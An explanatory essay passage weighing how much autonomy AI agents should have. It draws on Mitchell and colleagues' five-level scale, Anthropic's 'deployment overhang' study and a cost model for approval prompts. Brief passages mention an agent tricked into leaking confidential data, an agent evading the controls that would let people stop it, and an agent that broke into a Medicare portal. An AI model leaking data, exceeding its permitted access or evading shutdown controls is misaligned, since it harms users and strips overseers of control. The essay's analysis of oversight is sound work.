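Mitchell and colleagues propose a firm limit instead of a calculation. They argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, by which they mean systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They sort systems by how much of a program the AI model controls:

1. The model produces text, which has no effect on what the program does next.
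2. The model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and what to put into it.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

As the level of autonomy rises, people give up more control. Mitchell and colleagues examined how more autonomy affects the values that developers claim their agents serve, such as accuracy, efficiency and safety. For some values, the benefits grow along with the risks. An agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful, for instance. For others, autonomy mostly makes existing weaknesses worse. An agent that acts on a wrong answer, rather than just giving it as a chatbot would, may choose the wrong tool and make further mistakes.

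Mitchell and colleagues worry most about safety. An outsider could trick an agent into sending out confidential information, which criminals can use to damage the user's finances and find more victims. An agent with complete freedom to write code might also get around the controls that would let a person stop it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control and which they think offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

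Mitchell and colleagues point out that philosophers usually explain a person's actions by their beliefs, desires and reasons, and that there is no good evidence that AI agents have these in the usual sense. They conclude that the reasons for valuing agency in people don't count in favour of giving it to software. An AI agent's autonomy then needs to be justified by what it does for people.

The proposed limit is hard to apply. Coding agents write and run new code, which puts them at level 5, but if they run it in a sealed environment with no access to the internet or anyone's files, they are within predefined constraints and don't meet the definition. The constraints matter more than the ability to write code, because a level 4 agent with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a level 5 agent in a sealed environment. The argument is best read as a case for limits that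 the agent can't remove. The incident in which an agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal supports that case.

### Do people give agents too little latitude?

In a February 2026 study of its own products, Anthropic reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that agents could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It called this gap a "deployment overhang".

Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of work stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users were gradually letting existing models do more. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

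Anthropic also cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that one of Anthropic's models could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison was loose, since the five hours measured the difficulty of the tasks and not the agent's working time. An agent that fails half the time may be very useful for writing code that someone will test, but that failure rate is too high to let it make payments.

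The evidence shows that many users could save time by interrupting less. It is much weaker evidence of how much autonomy is safe, because it measures whether users got what they wanted. Anthropic's staff are expert users of their own product, and the company benefits when customers rely on agents more. The study also doesn't measure the burden on people outside the session. If an agent books a dozen viewings for a tenant, the tenant might be delighted, but the data would not include the effect on the landlords.

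Some of Anthropic's other figures suggest that people don't always match supervision to the task. Of the actions that its customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, 87% had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving every step is less practical when there are hundreds, but this means that people check one-line edits more often than work in which errors are harder to find. Actions that combined high risk with high autonomy were rare, however. For example, agents sent meeting reminders with little supervision but had much less independence when retrieving patients' medical records.

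Both sides treat autonomy as something to increase or limit for an agent as a whole. The cost model is a reason to decide separately for each kind of action. Suppose that reading an approval prompt takes €0.50 of the user's time and that one action in 100 is wrong. Suppose also that users catch 13.6% of the wrong actions, which is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. For every 1,000 actions, the prompts then cost €500 and prevent 1.36 mistakes, or about €370 per mistake prevented. They are worth that cost if a mistake would send €5,000 to the wrong account, but not if it would only misname a file.

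A user who makes this calculation will normally count only their own losses. A tenant loses nothing when a landlord's afternoon is wasted, so the tenant has no reason to approve each booking or limit how many the agent makes. The agent's supplier would have to set that limit, and would have little reason to do so unless it had to compensate the landlord for the lost time.
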